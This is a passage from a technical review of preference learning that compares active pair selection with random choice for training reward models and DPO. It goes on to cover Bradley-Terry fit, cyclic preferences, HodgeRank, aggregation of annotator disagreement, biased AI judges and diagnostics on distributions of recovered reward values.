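Melikidze and colleagues treat a difference of 0.02 on RewardBench 2 as significant, which is a low threshold because two runs of the same rule could easily differ by that much. When they repeated the selection and training with five seeds, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.011 for DeltaUCB and 0.025 for DRTS.

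The averages in this repeat test are also lower than the main results. DRTS gained 0.277 and DeltaUCB 0.282, nearly the same as random choice gained in its single run on the UltraFeedback prompts. The repeat test left out random choice, and the paper doesn't state the test's settings, so the figures may not be comparable.

Tuning may also have favoured the active rules. For each one, the researchers tried twelve combinations of settings and kept the one that scored best on RewardBench 2, the same benchmark they then used to compare the rules. Random choice has no such settings. Even if all twelve combinations were equally good, the best of twelve runs would score about 1.6 standard deviations above the average by luck. That margin is 0.041 for DRTS, more than its lead of 0.034 over random choice on the UltraFeedback prompts, and 0.018 for DeltaUCB, well below its lead of 0.061. DeltaUCB's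 advantage is therefore probably real but smaller than the main figure suggests, and the case for using DRTS to train reward models is weak.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, starts from the formula for the ideal policy under the drift penalty: the starting model's probabilities times exp(r/β), rescaled. Solving this for the reward gives

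r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + a constant for the prompt,

where π is the policy, π_ref is the starting model and β is the strength of the penalty. The constant cancels in the reward gap, and putting this gap into the Bradley-Terry loss gives the DPO loss for one label:

−log σ( β [ log( π(winner) / π_ref(winner) ) − log( π(loser) / π_ref(loser) ) ] ).

If β is 0.1 and training has doubled the winner's probability and halved the loser's, the implied reward gap is 0.1 × (log 2 + log 2) = 0.14, and the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.626. The policy thus acts as its own reward model, and its implied rewards measure how far training has moved each answer's probability.

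Melikidze and colleagues used DPO to train an eight-billion-parameter model on the pairs from each rule. They averaged its scores on four benchmarks, which cover mathematics, following instructions, truthfulness and how often an AI judge prefers its answers. Random pairs raised the average by 0.046, DRTS by 0.127 and DeltaUCB by 0.120. The researchers count a difference of 0.008 as significant. Much of the lead comes from the AI judge's preferences, where scores vary most, but DRTS and DeltaUCB still lead on the other three benchmarks, with average gains of 0.083 and 0.067, compared with 0.036 for random pairs.

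With either of these two rules, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs produced a better policy than 60,000 random pairs. Reward models needed about 40,000 chosen pairs to match what the full dataset achieved without active selection. So in this study, active selection cut the number of labels by at least five sixths for tuning a policy, but only by about a third for training a reward model.

The advantage also depended on the training method. IPO and SimPO are alternatives to DPO that also train the policy directly on pairs. The table shows the average gain on the four benchmarks with each method.

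| Rule | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.123 | 0.166 |
| DRTS | 0.127 | 0.158 | 0.181 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.126 | 0.175 |

With SimPO, the active rules beat random choice by no more than the standard deviation between runs (0.015). SimPO with random pairs also did better than DPO with either active rule. Anyone with a large set of random pairs could therefore have gained more by changing the training method than by reselecting the pairs. However, the active rules reached their best results with fewer labels under all three methods.

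### A test that found no gain

*Random Is Hard to Beat* reports the clearest negative result. It studies online DPO, a repeating cycle in which the current policy writes candidate answers, a judge labels some pairs, and the policy trains on them. The researchers used four models with up to seven billion parameters, 10,000 examples per task and three seeds. The active rule picked uncertain prompts first, then the pairs with the largest implied reward gaps. The main measure was how often a judge preferred the trained policy's answers to the starting model's.

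Models from the GPT-5 family were the strongest judges in the study. With these as judges, random choice had the higher win rate in all six comparisons:

| Task | Judge | Policy | Random | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Gemma-2B | 68.5% | 65.1% |
| Instruction following | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% |
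| Instruction following | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| Instruction following | GPT-5-nano | Qwen2.5-7B | 53.4% | 49.1% |

Random choice had the higher win rate in 17 of the study's 27 comparisons, some of which used weaker judges. But win rates from the weaker judges can mislead. One policy's win rate rose above 70 per cent even though the policy ended up returning only empty answers.

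For this reason the researchers also measured each policy's accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. Active selection sometimes seemed to preserve accuracy better. When they trained Gemma-2B for harmlessness with a safety-focused reward model as the judge, accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points on average with random pairs and hardly changed with active ones. But the standard deviation across the three random runs was 15.9 points, as one collapsed run and two normal ones would produce. When they trained Llama-3.2-3B to follow instructions with one of the weaker judges, accuracy instead fell by 9.4 points with active selection and rose by 1.1 with random pairs. Three seeds are too few to show that active selection prevents collapses.

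Active selection also took about 20 times as long as random selection. A cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy took 181 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for random selection.

The study tested only one active rule, so it gives no direct evidence about D-optimality or information gain. It also trained no separate reward model, so it gives no direct evidence about how best to choose labels for one that developers will use on its own. The researchers leave open whether the result would hold for models with 70 billion parameters or more.

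### Why the results differ

Melikidze and colleagues' rules and the one in *Random Is Hard to Beat* all look for large reward gaps, yet they had opposite results with DPO. A likely reason is that they chose from different pools of answers. Melikidze and colleagues used answers from 30 language models with between half a billion and 671 billion parameters. The best and worst answers to each prompt averaged 4.93 and 1.61 on the judge's five-point scale, so a good rule could find pairs that differed greatly in quality. In online DPO, all the answers come from one policy, so they are probably much closer in quality and a selection rule has smaller differences to choose from.

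The rules also started with different information. In online DPO, the policy begins as an exact copy of the starting model, so every implied reward gap is zero and the rule has no basis for choosing between pairs. The gaps become informative only as training proceeds. Melikidze and colleagues' selection model used embeddings from a network already trained as a reward model, which gave their rules useful information from the start. However, the count of 5,000 to 10,000 pairs leaves out the labels used to train that network. Developers working on a new subject or in a language with few existing labels, where saving labels matters most, might not have such a network.

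The purpose of the labels matters too. DPO learns from the contrast between two answers, so a few thousand pairs with clear differences go a long way. A reward model has to score many kinds of answer, including mediocre ones, and random pairs cover that range well. This may be why random choice was a much stronger competitor on RewardBench 2 than in policy training. (Whether a better benchmark score leads to a better policy is a separate question, covered in "Do these checks predict how well the reward model trains a policy?")

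Random choice is also harder to beat when labels are plentiful. DeltaUCB's lead over random choice on RewardBench 2 was 0.061 with 60,000 prompts, 0.039 with 80,000, and 0.023 with both 140,000 and 272,000. The prompt sets also differ in kind, so this is only suggestive. But the pattern is expected, because a large random sample contains most of the pairs that a rule would have picked.

Batch size explains less of the difference in results. Small batches helped the D-optimal rules in Shen and colleagues' experiments, but *Random Is Hard to Beat* also used small batches, of 64, and found no gain.

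### When a saved label is worth its cost

Active selection saves labels but uses more computing, because it requires many candidate answers to choose from. Melikidze and colleagues estimate that writing 30 answers to each UltraFeedback prompt took 600 hours of GPU time, judging all of them took another 600, and selecting the pairs took 32. In ordinary use, the judge would score only the two chosen answers per prompt, which would take about 40 hours and bring the total to about 670. Random choice requires only two answers per prompt, so writing and judging them would take about 80 hours.

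When an AI judge supplies the labels, the computing time needed to choose pairs removes most of the advantage of choosing them. Collecting 5,000 to 10,000 chosen pairs for DPO would take roughly 56 to 112 GPU hours, about the same as collecting 60,000 random pairs. For a reward model, collecting 40,000 chosen pairs would take about 450 GPU hours, over five times as long as collecting the random pairs they replace.

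Active selection makes the most economic sense when people do the labelling, provided that the gains found with AI judges carry over to them. Replacing 60,000 random pairs with 40,000 chosen ones saves 20,000 labels and adds about 380 GPU hours, or just over a minute of GPU time per label saved. A careful human comparison of two long answers costs far more than that.

There is little evidence on whether chosen pairs beat random ones when people do the labeling. The main comparisons with random choice all used labels from programs or AI models, except Zhao and Jun's experiments on HH-RLHF, which reused labels people had already given. None of these studies had people label both a rule's chosen pairs and a random set for comparison.

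Artificial labellers may make active selection look better than it would with people. The judge in Melikidze and colleagues' study scores each answer and picks the one with the higher score, so its labels never contradict each other. The reward model that labelled Shen and colleagues' pairs also puts every answer on one scale, and its labels may be easier for a small network to predict than a person's. People may take longer over near-ties and disagree about them more often, which would hurt rules that select close pairs.

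Zhou and Biyik tested their five methods on labels from human annotators. None predicted the held-out labels well, whether it chose pairs actively or at random. The researchers attribute this to differences in the annotators' preferences.

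## What is recovered when preferences do not fit a single scale?

Fitting a Bradley-Terry model produces values even when people's preferences don't follow a single scale. The preferences of Zhou and Biyik's human annotators may not have followed one.

### When the formula holds

If p is the probability that one output beats another, the Bradley-Terry model sets the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), equal to the difference between their rewards. These differences cancel around any loop, since (r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0, so the log-odds around the loop must also sum to zero. Strang, Abbott and Thomas (2020) prove the converse in *The Network HHD*, showing that preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop of compared pairs.

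Fitting the Bradley-Terry model is a stricter requirement than having a consistent ranking. In one of their examples, A beats B 99 per cent of the time, B beats C 99 per cent of the time, and A beats C 51 per cent of the time. The ranking A, B, C agrees with all three results, but under Bradley-Terry the first two imply that A beats C 99.99 per cent of the time.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give a condition based on how the data arise. Suppose that for each prompt x, the winning answers come from one distribution, p₊, and the losing answers come independently from another, p₋. The preferences then fit Bradley-Terry, and the value of answer y is

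r(x, y) = log( p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x) ).

A developer can therefore guarantee that the data fit the formula perfectly by taking every winner from a strong language model and every loser from a weak one. But the recovered value then measures only how much more likely the strong model is than the weak one to write that answer, so the reward model can still learn the wrong thing. Melikidze and colleagues got their worst reward model from a similar rule, which paired large models with small ones.

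### The closest fit depends on the pairs

When preferences don't fit, training finds the closest Bradley-Terry model, and Pukdee and colleagues show what "closest" means. With unlimited labels, the average loss is

constant + sum over pairs of (share of labels on the pair) × KL(p ‖ p̂),

where p is the true probability that the first output wins and p̂ is the fitted one. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, p log(p/p̂) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − p̂)), which is zero when the two probabilities agree and grows as they move apart.

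If the preferences fit Bradley-Terry, one set of values matches the preference probabilities for every pair, however the comparisons are divided among the pairs. The choice of pairs then affects only the precision of the values, provided that the pairs connect all the outputs. If the preferences don't fit, every set of values is wrong about some pairs, and each pair's share of the comparisons determines how much its error counts. Choosing different pairs then changes the recovered values, and collecting more labels on the same pairs doesn't correct for this.

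Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70 per cent of the time. If each pair has the same number of labels, the three outputs have identical records, so the model gives them equal values and predicts 50 per cent for every pair. If the C–A pair is left out, the model can match the other two win rates exactly by setting the A–B and B–C gaps in value to log(7/3), or about 0.85 each. The gap between A and C is then about 1.69, so the model predicts that A beats C 84 per cent of the time, but the true rate is 30 per cent.

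| Labels on C–A for every 100 on each other pair | Gap A–B | Predicted chance that A beats C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 84% | A, B, C |
| 10 | 0.63 | 78% | A, B, C |
| 50 | 0.20 | 60% | A, B, C |
| 100 | 0 | 50% | all equal |
| 200 | −0.16 | 42% | C, B, A |

The model in the first row has the lowest loss on its own labels, 0.61 per label compared with 0.69 when all pairs have equal numbers of labels. But its divergence from the truth, averaged over all three pairs, is about three times as large, 0.25 compared with 0.08.

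Only some active selection rules would reveal this. Suppose a separate-value model has many labels on A–B and B–C and none on C–A. The entropy rule keeps choosing the first two pairs, because their predicted win rate of 70 per cent is closer to a tie than the 84 per cent predicted for the third. The disagreement rule does the same, and Zhao and Jun's greedy rule treats the order of A and C as settled. D-optimality, information gain and the largest-gap rule would all choose C–A next, and labelling it would expose the error.

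### Comparisons that close a loop

If the graph of compared pairs has no loops, the comparisons can't reveal a cycle in the preferences. We can set one output's value to zero and find the others by following the links outwards, adding the observed log-odds at each step. Each link leads to an output whose value is not yet set, so the model can match every observed win rate, however badly the preferences on the unlabelled pairs contradict it.

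Each pair beyond those needed to connect the outputs closes a loop and provides one test of whether the preferences fit a single scale. Strang and colleagues show that a connected graph with N outputs and E labelled pairs has E − N + 1 independent loops. Among the ten-output designs, the chain and the star have none, the Petersen graph has 6, and comparing all pairs gives 36. A graph of a thousand outputs, each compared with ten random partners, has 4,001. HH-RLHF has no loops because each answer appears in only one comparison. In a feature-based model, loops can still form between kinds of answer, such as short answers with sources and long ones without. But if the log-odds around such a loop don't sum to zero, the features may simply be missing something people care about.

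The log-odds in the example add up to 3 × 0.847 = 2.54 around the loop, which is the log of how much likelier one cycle is than its reverse. If someone labels each pair once, the chance that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A is 0.7³, or 34.3 per cent. The chance of the reverse cycle is 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent. The ratio is 12.7, which is exp(2.54). Under Bradley-Terry the two cycles are always equally likely.

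Noise also produces cycles. With one label per pair, three equally good outputs form a cycle 25 per cent of the time, and the outputs in the example do so 37 per cent of the time. A developer would need roughly a hundred such triangles to tell these rates apart. Repeating the labels is a better way to test a single loop. The loop sum of 2.54 has a standard error of about 1.2 with ten labels per pair and 0.38 with a hundred. Strang and colleagues warn against filling in missing pairs at random, because doing so makes preferences look more cyclic than they are.

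*Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024) develops a formal test of whether comparisons come from a Bradley-Terry model. When every pair of n outputs has k labels, the smallest departure from the model that any test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nk). A large set of outputs therefore needs only a few labels per pair, but the matching lower bound assumes every pair has some labels.

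### Splitting the log-odds with HodgeRank

HodgeRank, a method from Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, measures how much of the data a single scale can explain. It takes the observed log-odds f_ij for each labelled pair and finds the values that minimise

sum over labelled pairs of w_ij (r_i − r_j − f_ij)²,

where w_ij is the number of labels on the pair. The fitted gaps r_i − r_j are the consistent part of the log-odds. What remains is the cyclic part, which no choice of values can explain.

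In the 70 per cent cycle, the consistent part is zero and the cyclic part is 0.85 on each link, which accounts for the whole sum of 2.54. Strang and colleagues' example has both parts. A beats B 99 per cent of the time, B beats C 99 per cent and A beats C 51 per cent. The log-odds are 4.60 for A over B, 4.60 for B over C and −0.04 for C over A, which sum to 9.15. With equal weights, the cyclic part is a third of this, 3.05, on each link. The consistent part is 1.55 for A over B, 1.55 for B over C and 3.09 for A over C. The cyclic part accounts for 66 per cent of the total squared log-odds, even though all three win rates agree with the ranking A, B, C. A large cyclic part is therefore a reason to doubt the sizes of the gaps, and sometimes the order too.

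Jiang and colleagues divide the cyclic part further, into inconsistency around triangles and inconsistency that appears only around longer loops. If most of the inconsistency is around triangles, the ranking may be reliable on a coarse scale but not among neighbours. In their example, diners disagree on how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group to the first. Sparse designs limit this analysis because they have few triangles. The Petersen graph has none, and the random graph with a thousand outputs has only about 120.

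AI judges show something like this local pattern. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) had two older OpenAI models compare the answers of three language models at a time. GPT-4-Turbo's judgments contradicted each other more as the compared models got closer in quality. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo was less consistent, and the size of the quality gap made little difference. The researchers suspect it couldn't tell good answers from bad ones and relied on biases instead.

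HodgeRank needs repeated labels for each pair when its inputs are log-odds, because the log-odds estimated from a single label are infinite. Jiang and colleagues also allow other inputs, such as the difference between the two outputs' win rates, which stays finite. But under Bradley-Terry preferences, those differences don't generally sum to zero around a loop, so a nonzero sum no longer shows that the Bradley-Terry model is wrong.

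If the cyclic part is large and real, a developer can model it. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) adds a cyclic term to the usual reward gap, designed to average to zero across an output's opponents. A developer can also train the policy on the pairwise preferences without converting them to values. In Nash learning from human feedback, the aim is a policy whose answers win at least half the time against those of any other policy. In the example, that policy gives A, B and C each a third of the time.

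### Residuals by output and by annotator

A residual is the difference between an observed result and the model's prediction. In the cycle example, with a hundred labels per pair, A beats B 70 times, while the model predicts 50. The standard deviation under the model is 5, so the result is four standard deviations from the prediction.

Adding up the residuals for each output hides the misfit. A wins 20 more comparisons than predicted against B and 20 fewer against C, so its total matches the prediction. The totals match in every separate-value fit without a prior, because fitting sets each output's expected wins equal to its actual wins. A useful check must look separately at an output's results against different kinds of opponent, or add up squared residuals.

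Fitting a linear feature-based model forces the residuals to cancel along each feature, so a developer looking for errors should group held-out comparisons by something that isn't a feature, such as the topic, the annotator or the model that wrote the answer.

Grouping comparisons by annotator can reveal disagreement that a loop test would miss. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators choose the more cautious of two answers 90 per cent of the time, and the other 40 per cent choose it only 10 per cent of the time. Overall, the cautious answer wins 58 per cent of comparisons, which a reward gap of 0.32 fits perfectly. But if each annotator has labelled 20 such pairs, the rate at which one annotator chooses the cautious answer has a standard error of 11 percentage points. A typical annotator's rate is about three standard errors above the predicted 58 per cent in the first group, and more than four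 below it in the second. This check works only if the dataset records who gave each label.

### Disagreement averaged into one scale

Cycles can arise even when every annotator is consistent. Suppose a third of annotators rank the outputs A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This is Condorcet's paradox. The log-odds around the cycle sum to 3 log 2, or about 2.08.

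A single reward has to settle such conflicts. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model that fits a separate value to each output, with all pairs labelled equally often, ranks outputs by their Borda score, which is the probability of beating a randomly chosen candidate. This rule favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others reject. Developers often replace several annotators' labels on a pair with the majority choice before fitting. The model then ranks outputs by how many majority contests they win, however narrow the majorities.

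Borda scores depend on which other candidates are present. For example, the 70 per cent cycle could include a near-copy of C that has the same win rates as C against A and B and ties with C. B usually beats both versions of C, and A usually loses to both, so if all pairs are labelled equally often, the values become 0.20 for B, 0 for both versions of C and −0.20 for A. The model then predicts that B beats A 60 per cent of the time, although A beats B 70 per cent of the time. Language models often produce many paraphrases of one answer, so the number of copies may reflect how the developer sampled the answers.

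Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Procaccia and others that gives less weight to answers in crowded regions of the embedding space. In this example, giving each of the two versions of C half weight makes all the values equal again. The correction depends on the embedding placing answers close together when people would consider them equivalent.

Ge and colleagues proved that a linear reward model based on features can also rank two answers in the wrong order when every annotator prefers the same one, even if the training data contain every comparison. This can happen because one set of weights has to fit all the pairs, and an error on a unanimous pair may add less to the training loss than errors on other pairs.

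The Borda rule counts how many comparisons an answer wins, but not how much the result matters to each person. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes an imaginary chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users come from high-income families, and most prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80 per cent of users gain 1 unit of benefit when the chatbot leaves it out, and 20 per cent lose 10 units. Users lose 1.2 units on average, but the comparisons give a reward gap of log 4, or 1.39, in favour of leaving it out. Fitting a model to numerical ratings by least squares would recover the average benefit if users could report their own benefit accurately.

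Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or instructions. They propose giving each output a distribution of values instead of a single value, so that a wide spread can signal hidden context. In HH-RLHF, where some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, the method detected the conflict without data on which labels came from which group. Penalising answers with widely spread values also made the reward model much less likely to rate harmful answers above safe ones in response to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training.

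Another approach is to model the annotators directly. The sensitivity β, used earlier to choose annotators, lets some follow the common scale more closely than others, but β can't represent different values well. In the example of the cautious answers, the minority would need a negative β, which treats them as reliably wrong. Personalised reward models instead let the weights vary with information about the annotator. Liu and colleagues point out that the developer must then decide what to estimate, such as an average reward, one for each group or one for each person.

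If each annotator gives only one label, a 50 per cent win rate could mean that everyone is indifferent or that two equal groups have strong opposing views, and collecting more labels of this kind can't always distinguish the two cases. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per annotator can do so under mild conditions. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models often favour one answer about as decisively when annotators disagree as when they agree, a problem discussed in "Do reward gaps predict how often people agree?"

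### When active selection exposes a judge's bias

AI judges can have biases that human annotators don't share, such as a taste for a certain style. In September 2026, Du, Zhang and colleagues, in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, showed that active selection can make such biases matter more. For a linear reward model, they consider

b = average over labelled pairs of (judge's probability − people's probability) × feature difference.

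If b is zero, the judge's errors cancel and the fit approaches the weights that describe people's preferences. Selecting different pairs changes the average, so b can be zero for random pairs but not for the chosen ones. Calibrating the judge against human labels on random pairs therefore doesn't ensure that b is zero for the chosen pairs.

Suppose people don't care whether an answer has bullet points, but the judge prefers longer answers. In half of all pairs the bulleted answer is longer, and the judge picks the bulleted answer 60 per cent of the time. In the other half it is shorter, and the judge picks it 40 per cent of the time. If pairs are selected at random, the judge picks the bulleted answer 50 per cent of the time overall, and the model correctly gives bullet points a weight of zero. If active selection instead takes 90 per cent of its pairs from those where the bulleted answer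 is longer, the overall rate rises to 58 per cent and the weight to 0.32. The model then wrongly represents people as liking bullet points, and more of the judge's labels on pairs selected this way would reduce the uncertainty in the weight without correcting it.

Du and colleagues correct for this by fitting the judge's deviations together with the reward:

log-odds of the judge's choice = (feature difference) · θ + W · a.

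Here θ holds the reward weights, W describes features of the pair that may influence the judge, and a measures how strongly they do. A smaller set of human labels depends only on θ. In the example, W is 1 when the bulleted answer is longer and −1 when it is shorter.

Estimating a uses up some of the information in the labels. What remains about θ is

A − C D⁻¹ Cᵀ,

where A is the Fisher information about θ when a is known, D is the information about a, and C measures how much the two overlap. With random pairs in the example, A and D are both 0.24 per label and C is zero, so nothing is lost. With the nine-to-one selection, C is 0.19 and only 0.09 remains, 36 per cent of the original amount. If all the pairs came from the first half, nothing would remain, because a taste for bullet points and a taste for length would predict the same choices.

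The selection rule, Nuisance-Adjusted Optimal Design (NAOD), chooses pairs by this remaining information and gives more weight to errors in θ that would change the policy most. The main comparison is with Target-info, which uses A without the subtraction but is otherwise identical.

They tested the rules on 49,635 Chatbot Arena comparisons that also had judgements from 17 AI judges. Each run used 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge labels. They averaged the results over 15 random splits of the data. Regret measures how much worse a policy based on the fitted rewards would do, using a reward model fitted to separate human labels as the standard.

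| Rule | Regret (thousandths) | Log loss on human labels | Accuracy on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.88 | 0.6727 | 58.22% |
| Entropy | 13.42 | 0.6784 | 57.10% |
| D-optimality | 2.45 | 0.6703 | 58.19% |
| Target-info | 2.81 | 0.6705 | 58.21% |
| NAOD | 1.99 | 0.6699 | 58.27% |

NAOD's regret was 29 per cent lower than Target-info's and 19 per cent lower than D-optimality's. It beat Target-info in 14 of the 15 splits. But its accuracy was only 0.05 percentage points above that of random selection, and none of the rules had a log loss much below 0.693, which is what a model would get by always predicting 50 per cent. The reward model used only two features per judge, which may explain why all the rules predicted human choices so poorly.

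All five rules used the same joint fit, so the experiment shows the benefit of accounting for the bias when choosing pairs. It doesn't measure how much harm active selection does when nobody corrects for the bias. Tests that use one model both to label the pairs and to score the result, such as the one by Shen and colleagues, can't measure it either, because they treat that model's preferences as the truth.

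The correction also needs earlier data in which people and the judge labelled the same pairs, so the developer can work out what sways the judge. The Chatbot Arena test used 8,575 such comparisons, which don't count towards the budgets above. In a simulation with 960 human and 960 judge labels, NAOD did worse than Target-info when there was little earlier data. The two did about equally well when there were as many earlier comparisons as new judge labels, and NAOD did better when there were twice as many.

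## What can the distribution of recovered values reveal?

In the Chatbot Arena test, the five selection rules had nearly the same log loss on human labels, although the policies based on their rewards differed widely in regret. A single score of this kind hides most of what a reward model has learned. Three plots of the values can show more:

- each answer's value minus the average value for its prompt
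- the reward gap in each labelled pair, preferred answer minus rejected answer
- the values of all preferred and all rejected answers, as two overlaid histograms

### Why pooling values across prompts misleads

The overlaid histograms are the easiest to misread, because each prompt's values include a constant that comparisons within the prompt can't fix.

Suppose a model assigns every preferred answer a value exactly 1 higher than the rejected answer to the same prompt, so it orders every pair correctly. If its overall level varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 3, the histograms of values for preferred and rejected answers overlap by 87 per cent, and a randomly drawn preferred answer has a higher value than a randomly drawn rejected answer only 59 per cent of the time. A developer looking only at the histograms could easily conclude that the model had learned almost nothing.

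A wide, smooth pooled histogram can also be misleading, because a model that gives all the answers to a prompt the same value can still produce one if that value varies between prompts.

Subtracting each prompt's average value removes the arbitrary constant. With only two answers per prompt, this leaves plus or minus half the gap between their values, so the developer can simply plot the gaps, subtracting the rejected answer's value from the preferred one's. Some gaps should be negative, because annotators disagree. If nearly all gaps are positive on the training pairs but a third are negative on held-out comparisons, the model has memorised its training labels.

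### Shapes that come from the design

The choice of pairs can almost completely determine the histogram of recovered values. When each output appears in only one comparison, a model that fits a separate value to each output, with a standard normal prior, recovers only two values, 0.34 and −0.34, whatever the true qualities. These are the values v and −v that maximise log σ(2v) − v². If the true values follow the prior, the squared correlation between true and recovered values is only 0.13. A prior with variance 10 moves the two recovered values to 1.06 and −1.06 without adding any information.

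With more labels per output, the recovered values form a smooth curve instead of spikes, but the curve may be just as uninformative. Suppose a thousand equally good outputs each have 20 comparisons with random partners. Their recovered values roughly follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.46. About one of the thousand wins 17 or more of its comparisons by luck, and the model predicts that it would beat an average output about 85 per cent of the time.

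Clusters can also come from the design, as in the anime example from *Resorting Media Ratings*, where one-sided comparisons split the values into three groups. The tool then sorts the values into levels whose sizes the user sets, so the user chooses the final distribution. In the sample run, 8 series got the lowest level, 12 the middle one and 3 the highest.

There is also no correct shape to compare a histogram with. *Resorting Media Ratings* argues that the quality of a work is closer to the product of its parts than to their sum, which would give a skewed distribution instead of a bell curve. People also choose what to watch, so the works they rate are not a random sample. Both arguments apply to chatbot answers, since one serious error can ruin an otherwise good answer, and the answers come from models that have already been trained, so they are not a random sample either.

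### Telling faults from innocent causes

**A narrow range.** If all the answers to a prompt have nearly the same value, the model may have missed what people care about, or a strong penalty may have shrunk the gaps. But the answers may really be similar, especially if one policy wrote them all. A developer can test this by adding answers of known quality, such as a correct solution and a copy with a wrong result. If the gap between those two is also tiny, the model is at fault. (Whether a narrow range slows policy training is a question for "Do these checks predict how well the reward model trains a policy?")

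The annotators also affect the width. Halving their sensitivity β halves the recovered gaps, even when they compare the same answers. In educational comparative judgement, where examiners compare pupils' work two pieces at a time, researchers partly attribute the width to the judges. Kimbell (2021), in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, describes a scheme by Rangel-Smith and Lynch in which a standard deviation of 0 means that judges are choosing at random, 1.9 to 2.5 suggests inexperienced judges and 6.6 suggests experts. Having several annotators label the same pairs shows how consistent they are.

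A value far from the rest may belong to a terrible answer, such as an empty one, or to an output that has won or lost every comparison. Refitting with a weaker prior separates the two cases, because the value changes much more if the output has won or lost every comparison. If an output wins all ten of its comparisons with average opponents, changing the prior variance from 1 to 10 increases its value from 1.63 to 3.36. If it wins eight of the ten, the value rises only from 0.90 to 1.31. In a feature-based model, the developer should read the outputs with extreme values, since a policy could exploit a model that mistakenly scores a strange text above every good answer.

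Two clusters of recovered values may correspond to two real kinds of answer, such as refusals and full replies, or right and wrong solutions to a maths problem. They may also result from which outputs annotators compared. A few new labels on pairs with one output from each cluster can help distinguish these explanations. If the clusters are real, most of the new labels will favour the output from the higher-valued cluster, but if they come from missing or one-sided comparisons, the labels will be mixed and will bring the clusters closer together.

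The distribution can reveal saturation, where many outputs share almost the same high value. The outputs may be equally good, or the scorer may be unable to distinguish between good answers. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) reports the distribution for an AI judge, GPT-4.1-nano, which scored each answer directly instead of learning a reward from comparisons. The judge gave exactly 0.85 to 61 per cent of the 480 answers. It scored 86 per cent at 0.85 or higher, compared with 48 per cent for GPT-5, which supplied the reference scores. The correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.39.

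Much of this bunching hid differences that the stronger model detected. Sood's figures imply that the judge gave both answers the same score in about 40 per cent of the pairs where GPT-5 gave them different scores. When the judge's scores did differ, it agreed with GPT-5 on the better answer 73.6 per cent of the time. Sood concludes that such judges are better at comparing answers than at measuring them.

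A smaller test on 49 pairs of answers to the same prompt weakens that conclusion. The judge tied on 23 pairs and agreed with GPT-5 on 22 of the other 26, or 85 per cent. But 18 of those 22 agreements were on comparisons with an intentionally unhelpful policy. On the other eight untied pairs, the judge agreed with GPT-5 four times, no better than chance. The ties partly reflected real similarity, since the judge tied on 12 of 14 pairs involving a near-copy of the original policy but on 2 of 20 involving the unhelpful one.

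A reward model trained on comparisons has no fixed maximum, but the gaps between its rewards can level off in a similar way. At a gap of 5, widening the gap by one more unit reduces the loss by only about 0.004, so training does little to widen gaps that are already large.

The distribution can show whether values depend on an answer's length or source. If values rise with length, the model may be rewarding padding, or the longer answers may contain more useful detail. A developer can test this by lengthening answers with repetition or shortening them without removing content. A good model should not give the padded version a higher value.

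Plotting values separately for each language model that wrote the answers can reveal a similar problem. Better models should get higher values, but a reward model can learn to score answers by their source's style instead of their quality. For example, Melikidze and colleagues' rule of always favouring the larger model could produce well-separated histograms even though its reward model was poor. Testing whether the reward model correctly orders answers from the same source can detect this.

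### Separating real spread from noise

Identical outputs can get a wide range of values, so the width of a histogram means little until the developer has subtracted the noise. Researchers in educational comparative judgement do this with the scale separation reliability:

reliability = (observed variance − mean squared standard error) / observed variance.

If the recovered values have a variance of 1.44 and the mean squared standard error is 0.36, the reliability is (1.44 − 0.36) / 1.44 = 0.75. Three quarters of the observed variance reflects real differences, and the true values have an estimated standard deviation of 1.04, compared with 1.2 for the recovered values. For the thousand equally good outputs, the observed variance and the mean squared standard error are almost the same, so the reliability is close to zero.

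Kimbell describes e-scape, a project at Goldsmiths, University of London, in which 28 judges compared 357 design portfolios. The recovered values had a standard deviation of almost 3 and a typical standard error of 0.67, which gives a reliability of 0.95.

Verhavert, Furlong and Bouwer, in *The Accuracy and Efficiency of a Reference-Based Adaptive Selection Algorithm*, cite a meta-analysis in which a reliability of 0.70 took at least 14 comparisons per item and 0.90 took 37. At 37 comparisons each, a thousand outputs would need 18,500 labels.

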